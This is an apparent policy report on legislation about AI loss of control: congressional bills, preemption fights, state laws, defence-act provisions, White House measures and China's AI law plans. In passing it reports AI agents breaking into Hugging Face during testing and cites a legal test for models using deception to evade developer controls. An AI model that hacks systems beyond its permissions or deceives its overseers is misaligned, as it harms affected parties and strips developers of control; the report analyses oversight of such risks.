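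Johnson's argument is stronger against some bills than others. It is a serious objection to Sanders and Casar's proposed pause, which would stop American developers before any agreement with China existed. It has some force against S. 2938, whose tests have no deadline. But it is a weak objection to a duty to report incidents, because writing a report takes staff time but does not delay a training run.

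Congress can also protect the lead by restricting chip exports, which does not require leaving American developers alone. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that lawmakers had agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the third would require a way to track advanced chips that leave the country. These measures would slow Chinese developers directly. They also suggest that Congress can agree fairly quickly when a bill concerns China.

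### The expected veto

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. WLRN reports that he also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He doesn't seem to have threatened to veto any of these bills by name, and he had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, so he might sign a narrow one. But sponsors of a broader bill had to expect a veto.

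If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In the outgoing Congress, that would have required dozens of House Republicans and about 20 Republican senators to vote against their own president. Republican leaders also have little reason to spend floor time on a bill that a veto will probably kill, especially if the vote forces their members to choose between the president and worried voters.

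### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends on the group's own assumptions.

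In 2025 Republicans tried to get preemption without federal safety rules in return. A budget bill would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The vote showed that senators would not leave AI with almost no rules for a decade, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would accept preemption in a bill that also contained federal rules.

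Trump then tried to restrain the states himself. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the time, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

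Pressure on states can work without a court ruling, however. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

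#### Why preemption became the price

Only Congress can override state laws across a whole field, which gives supporters of preemption a reason to negotiate. Many Republicans would not normally vote for new duties on developers, but might if the same bill overrode stricter duties in California and New York. Many Democrats want federal safety rules and need Republican votes to pass them. The industry would see a federal law without preemption as one more set of rules.

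Obernolte and Trahan tried to strike this bargain in a June 2026 draft that combined federal rules with a three-year block on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would block only a few kinds of state requirements, including incident reporting.

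After the election, Trahan asked for better terms, and on 19 November she published an outline of a rewrite with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. If a federal law gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state law gave it 24, the July bill would remove the state deadline, while Trahan's rewrite would keep it.

Other comparisons would be harder. If a state allowed 15 days but covered many more kinds of incident, it is unclear who would decide whether its law was more protective. The rewrite also gives Republicans much less in exchange for their votes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

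Not all Republicans want preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said in a debate on 1 December that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes his objection to a three-year block: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A bill that preempted state law only on those risks might therefore be acceptable to people on both sides if the federal duties were strong enough.

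### What California, New York and Illinois have enacted

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. The state law took effect the following January. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

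The California law covers loss of control only in part. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. So does a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on the rule about deception.

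New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which the FRONTIER Act was also meant to override.

Federal drafters seem to have borrowed from the states. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and a test for deception very close to California's. These state laws are mainly about transparency, and California's does not require a kill switch or let officials stop a dangerous model. Even so, California's law had put a binding duty in force at a time when Congress had only proposed bills.

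### What Congress has enacted

Congress has passed some provisions on human control of AI, almost all in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Leaders treat this act as must-pass legislation, so members try to attach other measures to it.

| Defence act | Provision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025, enacted | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | A statement of policy, with no penalty |
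| Fiscal year 2025, enacted | Yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons | Ends in 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026, enacted | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons | May come up to 30 days after the waiver |
| Fiscal year 2026, enacted | A common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Assessments of major systems not due until January 2028 |
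| Fiscal year 2026, enacted | A Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI | Ends in December 2027 |
| Fiscal year 2027, Senate committee text | A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not law by early December 2026 |

#### The Pentagon's steering committee

Creating the steering committee is probably the closest Congress has come to legislating on loss of control. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members must prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). They must also examine whether people could override such systems, and write guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". Lawfare notes that the statute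 does not define AGI, a term commonly used for AI that could do most jobs that require human thinking.

The committee need only meet once every three months, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and that its senior members may delegate the work to subordinates. As of 30 June, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so this is only weak evidence of a delay, but Congress gave itself few ways to notice one.

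The framework for assessing models requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year within the department, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and an equally capable system inside the Pentagon could be excluded because it was also still in testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the other AI sections of the 2026 act, which include a ban on the Pentagon's use of products from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of these sections instruct government bodies, so a private developer could lose control of a model it was testing for its own purposes without breaking any of them.

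#### Nuclear weapons and the 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties, including Lieu, had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had also wanted to ban.

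The draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safes that allow manual control. These requirements resemble the kill switch that Lieu and Moran propose for commercial AI. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona contributed some of the language. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), his amendment would write a 2023 Pentagon policy on human oversight into law, and it came just after Trump told the Pentagon to revise that policy and deploy AI faster.

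The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. Negotiators from the two chambers had not released their compromise by 4 December, so the public did not yet know which of these provisions had survived.

### The November election and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become speaker in January, and Senate Democrats chose Schumer to lead them again.

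In an exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. In a slightly more specific AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, but that could also reflect worries about jobs.

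The 120th Congress will start on 3 January 2027. Any bill reintroduced then will have a new number and no cosponsors, and will have to start again in committee. For most of the AI safety bills this is a small loss, because they had made little progress.

Several members have announced plans:

- Lieu intends to pursue the Kill Switch Act again.
- Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build new models with little human involvement.
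- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who disable safety measures.
- Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and has now won a seat in the House, wants federal safety standards and independent checks that developers meet them.

More than two dozen House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is one of its three co-chairs. The members plan to help write bills and to assess AI incidents quickly, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no subpoena power, so they will depend on what those contacts choose to tell them.

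Supporters of a select committee on AI hope it could unite the scattered work. Jeffries had not ruled one out in October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it in November to protect their own jurisdictions. Without the power to approve bills, the committee would probably end up like the earlier working groups.

The election lets Democrats choose the committee chairs and control the floor, so a Republican chair will no longer be able to keep a safety bill from a vote. But even if all Senate Democrats vote together, they will still need four Republicans to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, on the count so far, 31 Republicans in the House. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might align their bills with the White House's legislative framework from March. That could make Trump more likely to sign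 them, but the framework's main subjects, such as child safety and electricity costs, have little to do with loss of control.

Sponsors could also follow the example of the chip bills and attach a safety duty to the next defence act. Trump could veto that too, though Congress overrode his veto of a defence act on 1 January 2021. However, the armed services committees write the bill mainly for the Pentagon, and a duty on private developers would also need the agreement of other committees.

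## What the White House has done, and whether Congress is ahead of it

A president can issue an executive order without floor time or 60 votes in the Senate, and the next president can cancel it just as easily. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Trump's administration has since taken seven main steps on advanced AI, none of which restores those requirements. The table describes these steps as of early December 2026, unless it gives another date.

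| Step | Does it concern loss of control? | Does it bind developers? | Does it rest on a specific statute? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | As a research problem | No | No | Policy, addressed mainly to agencies |
| Model testing by CAISI | Partly, through research | No | Only on general law about AI research and standards | Voluntary |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Not among its main subjects | No | No; it asks Congress for new laws | Proposal |
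| Security review, August 2026 | No; it measures hacking ability | No | No | Contents unpublished as of 10 September |
| Accord with six companies, 29 September 2026 | Yes, in substance | No | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | Indirectly, through AI incidents | No | No | Report due about 1 February 2027 |
| Dialogue with China, agreed September 2026 | Yes, in part | No | No | Details of the alert channel unclear in mid-November |

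### Research and testing

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* deals with controllability in a short passage on research. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

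The passage is mostly about reliability. The armed forces cannot safely use a system they cannot predict. A system that hides what it is doing is a different worry, but the same research could help with both. The plan put the administration on record about the control of AI two months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, S. 2938.

Part of this work went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing centre, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. The plan also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. CAISI needs the developers' cooperation because no federal law requires them to show it anything. NIST's work on AI does have some basis in statute. A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) cites the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which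 Congress passed as part of a defence act to direct several agencies' work on AI. That law supports research and standards but does not give CAISI power over companies.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for the AI laws it wanted. AP summarises the requests as protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. The framework did not ask for a kill switch or a duty to report incidents, though it would have been a natural place to do so. It came four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may partly explain the omission, but the White House does not seem to have sent Congress a revised version since.

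### The voluntary security review

The administration became more interested in testing after April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft asked for 90 days of access to models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed the order. On 2 June Trump signed a version that limited access to 30 days.

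The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly this procedure:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides.
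3. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair weaknesses early.

The developer can decline to take part. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the law, and it says the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

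The classified tests measure only part of what matters for loss of control. They measure hacking skill, which would help a model escape and undermine human control, but the order includes no check for whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. A model that hacks only on request could get the same score as one that also hacks unprompted.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This provision is aimed at human criminals and would be hard to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face six weeks later, because no person had directed the attack and, as Paul Ohm told the Senate, hacking laws generally require proof of intent.

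The agencies had 60 days to design the review and met their deadline of 1 August. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

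It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it, but this doesn't justify withholding the rules of the scheme. A coalition ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity made this distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories feared that a scheme known only to the largest companies would favour them. They also pointed out that Congress needed to see the framework to write safeguards into law.

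A voluntary review can also put companies under pressure. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. A company in that position might not feel free to refuse a review. Clear statutory rules would protect developers from such pressure better than a secret framework does.

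### Trump on takeover and kill switches

On 14 September Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a "hoax", although he had reportedly spoken in favour of kill switches before. The two positions can be consistent, because an AI system that could damage a power grid by mistake would need a kill switch even if it posed no risk of a takeover, just as factory machines need emergency stops. But his claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to keep a switch. Neither his June order nor the September accord calls for developers to have one.

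He also questioned why AI executives were asking for rules, and WLRN quotes him as asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Some suspicion is reasonable, because executives sometimes support regulation that will hurt smaller rivals more. But if the rules would bankrupt their own companies, as Trump suggested, the executives' support would be a reason to take their warning more seriously. He may have thought they were mistaken about the danger, but in that case their motives do not matter.

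### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to four layers of checks: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

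The accord is the administration's clearest text on loss of control, although it does not use the term. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes it at length, companies must monitor their models' "alignment" and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In July, OpenAI's agents had done the kind of thing the second requirement is meant to prevent. The accord also covers training, which S. 2938 largely leaves out.

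American public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But federal law requires those accounting checks, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Trump saw this as a strength and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so the government would not automatically learn of a serious failure.

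On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 31 December as the deadline for forming the internal teams and hiring auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the same day. But for the technical controls meant to keep models out of other systems, the companies promised only a roadmap and timeline by the end of December, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026, in Portuguese). The companies may therefore hire auditors before they have many controls to audit.

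The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. This would help a sponsor of such a bill in the next Congress, because a company would find it awkward to call a duty unworkable after publicly promising to carry it out. If Congress enacted the same commitments with penalties, it would also answer Blumenthal's objection that a moral commitment is unenforceable.

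### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new term includes advanced AI that already exists, so it covers much more than the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban, and people could easily confuse the two.

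Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from this order, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end about four weeks after the new Congress starts.

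The Super Intelligence Force's most relevant task is to review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures. Under its charter, it is to recommend a stronger response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But a general duty on developers to tell the federal government when they lose control of a model would almost certainly need a new law. The Force could recommend such a law in its report on the federal role, but is not required to.

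Clayton's own comments were mostly about competition. In Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he argues that "not being first" increases the risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make those risks easier to address. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but weaker for loss of control, because the leading developer is likely to be the first to build a system that nobody can manage.

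### The dialogue with China

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

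Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Few members of the administration had come so close to endorsing human control of AI as a policy goal. He said the talks would advance at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

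If AI agents escaped from a company in one country and broke into computers in the other, the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a quick message through an alert channel could prevent retaliation. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No public account of these details seems to have appeared by early December.

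Washington also cannot warn Beijing about an incident American officials don't know about, and no general federal law requires developers to report one. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would give officials information to share with Beijing, so in this case the president's diplomacy would work better if Congress had passed a bill.

### The case that Congress is ahead

Members of Congress heard direct warnings about systems escaping human control in July 2023. Jill Tokuda raised the international side of the problem in June 2025, well before the administration agreed on an alert channel. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defined loss of control that September, exactly a year before Trump signed the accord. The Action Plan's passage on control narrows Congress's lead over the White House, but the plan did not describe an AI system that evades its developers.

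Congress is much more clearly ahead on proposed duties. Its published bills set out how quickly a developer would have to report an incident under the FRONTIER Act, what would allow officials to order a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act, and the penalties for disobeying. The administration has published no comparable duty. Companies and critics can also find mistakes in a published bill, such as the Kill Switch Act's exception for "structured testing". Only a small group can check the August review in the same way.

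Congress can also make rules that are harder to undo. A president of another party revoked Biden's order after taking office, but repealing a statute takes a vote of both chambers and normally a president's signature. Even a modest reporting law might therefore achieve more over ten years than a stricter executive order.

### The case that Congress is behind

None of the bills has made a developer do anything. The law firm Arnold & Porter called the June order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI (*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Since then the executive has finished its review framework, persuaded six companies to accept commitments with set dates and opened talks with China, the only other country with a comparable AI industry. Congress cannot negotiate with China, and its letters to OpenAI seem to have produced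 little. Even Schumer presented Congress as the fallback, saying "If Trump does not act, Congress must," according to The Straits Times.

The executive has also used its powers to compel companies, through export controls on two Anthropic models and the FTC's investigation of the large developers. Congress deserves some of the credit because it passed the statutes that grant both powers, but it passed them for other purposes, and the agencies applied them to AI.

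However, much of this activity concerns misuse. The export controls responded to the models' hacking abilities, and the August review is based on tests of the same abilities. These measures may make a catastrophe less likely, but officials cannot learn from them whether people can still control a model. The executive's work on loss of control itself consists mainly of a research programme, a voluntary accord and an unfinished dialogue. Its best claim to be ahead of Congress is on information, because agencies can examine models that Congress has never seen. They do so, however, on terms that the companies accept and the public cannot read.

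### Whose view a bill represents

The case that Congress is ahead depends heavily on bills, and a bill needs only one sponsor. Three of the 100 senators sponsor S. 2938, and six of the 435 House members sponsor the FRONTIER Act. These sponsors are not typical of their colleagues. Hawley disagrees with much of his own party about regulation, and the committee chairs and leaders who could have advanced the bills did not.

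Few members are sponsors, but the rest are not necessarily opposed. Many have never had to take a position, because there has been no vote. The sponsors come from both parties, and more than two dozen House members have joined the new AI safety caucus, so concern is clearly wider than the number of sponsors suggests. But only a vote can show whether a majority would accept the burdens of a particular duty.

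Both chambers have passed only much smaller measures on human control of AI, such as the one creating the Pentagon's steering committee. These bind the executive branch but not private developers.

A bill is also more comparable to an unsigned draft order than to a signed one. An early draft of the June order, for example, would reportedly have made vetting compulsory. People in both branches have therefore drafted compulsory checks on frontier models, but neither branch has adopted them. The members of Congress who drafted these bills are ahead of the White House because they published their proposals and addressed loss of control as well as hacking, but Congress as an institution is not ahead. A committee vote for one of the bills in the new year would be the first sign that Congress as a whole was moving towards its members' position.

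## How a comprehensive AI law entered, left and re-entered China's plans

Members of Congress have published their bills, but Chinese officials, who have promised AI legislation since 2017, have never published a draft of a comprehensive law. Observers therefore study the wording of plans, reports and press conferences, where a missing phrase can make news. In May 2025 the State Council stopped listing a draft AI law, after doing so for two years. In May 2026 it promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. The NPC Standing Committee's plan hardly changed in either year.

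### What a place in a plan commits anyone to

A law can appear in the State Council's annual plan in three ways. The strongest is a place on the list of drafts that the State Council intends to submit to the Standing Committee. This list gives the agencies responsible for drafting each law. A second list covers drafts that the State Council is "preparing to submit" (预备提请). In the plans for 2025 and 2026, the second list gives titles but no drafters. The plan's opening text also sets priorities for whole subjects and can mention a subject that has no draft law on either list.

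The Standing Committee's plan sorts projects differently, into bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory projects (预备审议项目). NPC Observer (2024) calls the preparatory ones "backup projects" and expects most of them to become law eventually, though probably not to come up for review that year. After the named laws in this group, a clause covers subjects that have no titled bill, which included AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Under the clause, "relevant parties" are to get on with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will arrange a review if circumstances justify it. The clause names no drafter and sets no deadline. The relevant parties could also comply by writing several narrow laws instead of one broad one.

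Preparatory projects can still move quickly. Twelve of the laws listed as preparatory in the NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2024 (*全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划*, 2024) had moved up to the review lists in its plan for 2025 (*全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划*, 2025). During 2025 the Standing Committee also reviewed at least six drafts that the 2025 plan had listed as preparatory, including a medical security law and a revision of the Trademark Law.

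Other projects wait for years or move back to an earlier stage. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) still lists a telecommunications law as preparatory, as it was in 2024 and 2025. A revision of the State Compensation Law moved up to the first-review list in 2025 but was back among the preparatory projects a year later. AI's place in the plan is therefore a poor guide to how soon a bill might arrive, although a subject with no named bill is probably further from review than the named laws listed beside it.

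### A named draft in 2023 and 2024

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set a goal of having a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. A 2021 plan for building the rule of law called for timely research on legal questions raised by AI. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, recounted this history in the newspaper Legal Daily in May 2025. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated much of the article. As Zhang describes them, neither plan required one comprehensive AI law. A collection of narrower laws and regulations could have met the 2025 target.

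The State Council went further in 2023, when it put a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in its annual plan. It did so again in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024). Both times, the draft was on the list of those it was preparing to submit, the weaker of the plan's two lists.

Some readers missed the distinction between bills due for submission that year and bills listed without a date. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council would submit the draft for review in 2024. The 2024 plan did list 21 bills for submission that year, as National Law Review (2024) reported, but the AI law was not among them. The plan gave its title without promising a date.

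The Standing Committee was vaguer. It began a new term in 2023 with a five-year legislative plan, which its annual plans divide by year. The Party's Central Committee approves such five-year plans. The 2024 plan scheduled 39 bills for review, none of them on AI. AI appeared instead in the clause listing subjects, which included "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展) along with cyber governance and the tax system.

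In those two years the State Council was slightly ahead of the legislature, because its plans named a specific law while the Standing Committee's named only a theme. The difference may mean little, since the Standing Committee cannot review a State Council draft until the State Council submits it.

### What changed in 2025, and what stayed

The first sign of caution in 2025 came in March, in the Standing Committee's annual work report. The report scheduled 34 bills and separately promised more research on legislation for emerging fields such as AI, the digital economy and big data, according to China Daily. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution about a comprehensive law, at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States.

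On 14 May, the State Council and the Standing Committee both released their annual plans. Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) described the State Council's plan as focused on key sectors, emerging industries and foreign-related matters. The plan's annex, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), lists 16 drafts for submission and another 25 in preparation, and the AI law is not among them. According to Zhang, the State Council instead wrote of advancing "legislation for the sound development of AI".

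In 2025 the Standing Committee kept AI in the same clause as the year before, with the same instruction to get on with research and drafting. The only change nearby was that "cyber governance" had become "dealing with illegal conduct online". The Standing Committee had not scheduled an AI law in 2024, so it is wrong to say that the NPC removed one from its 2025 agenda. The State Council did remove a title from its second list.

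The change in wording still mattered, because a title implies one law, while "legislation" can mean any number of them. The State Council had been slightly ahead of the legislature but had now adopted its looser wording. The two bodies therefore described their intentions in almost the same words, and Zhang wrote that the two plans "echo each other".

#### Proposals from NPC delegates

At the March 2025 session, several delegates, including Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a national AI law. They argued that existing laws on data and personal information each covered only one element of AI, and that local regulations could not deal with systems used across the country. Their law would have sorted AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that needed transparency and low-risk systems. It would also have given the industry funding,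 talent programmes and a development plan. The points Legal Daily published do not include loss of control, though the prohibited category could in principle cover some systems that nobody can shut down.

Legal Daily put the proposal on its front page on 17 June, a month after the State Council's change, and the NPC's website reposted the article the same day. Changhao (2025), in *May 2025*, finds that the Standing Committee has been screening delegates' bills more strictly before they reach it, apparently to discourage those that do not match official priorities. The repost therefore suggests that an AI law had not become unwelcome. But the delegates' efforts do not seem to have moved the project forward. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* reports that the NPC committees that handled the year's bills gave no meaningful update on the AI law in their year-end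 reports.

### Why the State Council may have dropped the draft

The State Council does not seem to have publicly explained the change. Outsiders have offered several explanations, and some fit the dates better than others.

#### Fear of slowing the industry

The best evidence that lawmakers worried about industry is a speech on the future AI law by Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. He gave it at a conference in Beijing in July 2024. According to Geopolitechs, an official in his position needs the commission's approval to speak at such an event, so his remarks probably reflected its view. Wang said that AI carried risks but that people should not exaggerate them, and that too much concern for safety could lead to stagnation. He said that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. He also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865,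 which required someone to walk in front of each self-propelled vehicle, as a warning about how early regulation had hurt British carmaking.

The newsletter's summary of Wang's list of challenges from AI includes intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but not loss of control. This matters for the argument about stagnation because a lawmaker who thinks of AI risk as copyright disputes and data leaks will accept less economic cost to reduce it than one who thinks of a system that resists shutdown.

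The speech is good evidence of caution, but it came two months after the State Council had listed the draft law for a second time. Because the law was listed despite this caution, the caution explains the slow pace much better than it explains why the title disappeared in May 2025. After the speech, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact the law for at least two or three years, and so far that has been right.

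#### Competition with the United States

Wang spent much of his speech comparing Chinese, American and European approaches and what each meant for industry, and he often mentioned competition between major powers. Mike Johnson made nearly the same argument from the American side when he warned about losing the race to China. Geopolitechs describes how the two positions reinforce each other. Some American companies had cited China's lack of a national AI law as a reason for the United States not to regulate strictly.

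The explanation fits the spring of 2025 reasonably well, because MLex mentioned the rivalry in March, before either plan came out. But no official seems to have given it as the reason for the change. It is also hard to separate from the worry about industry, since both involve the fear that Chinese companies will fall behind.

#### Disagreement among ministries

A comprehensive AI law would affect many ministries, and each would have reasons to protect its own powers. In 2026 officials from the Justice Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning agency, spoke publicly about the law, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had written most of the binding rules. These bodies could easily disagree over who should lead.

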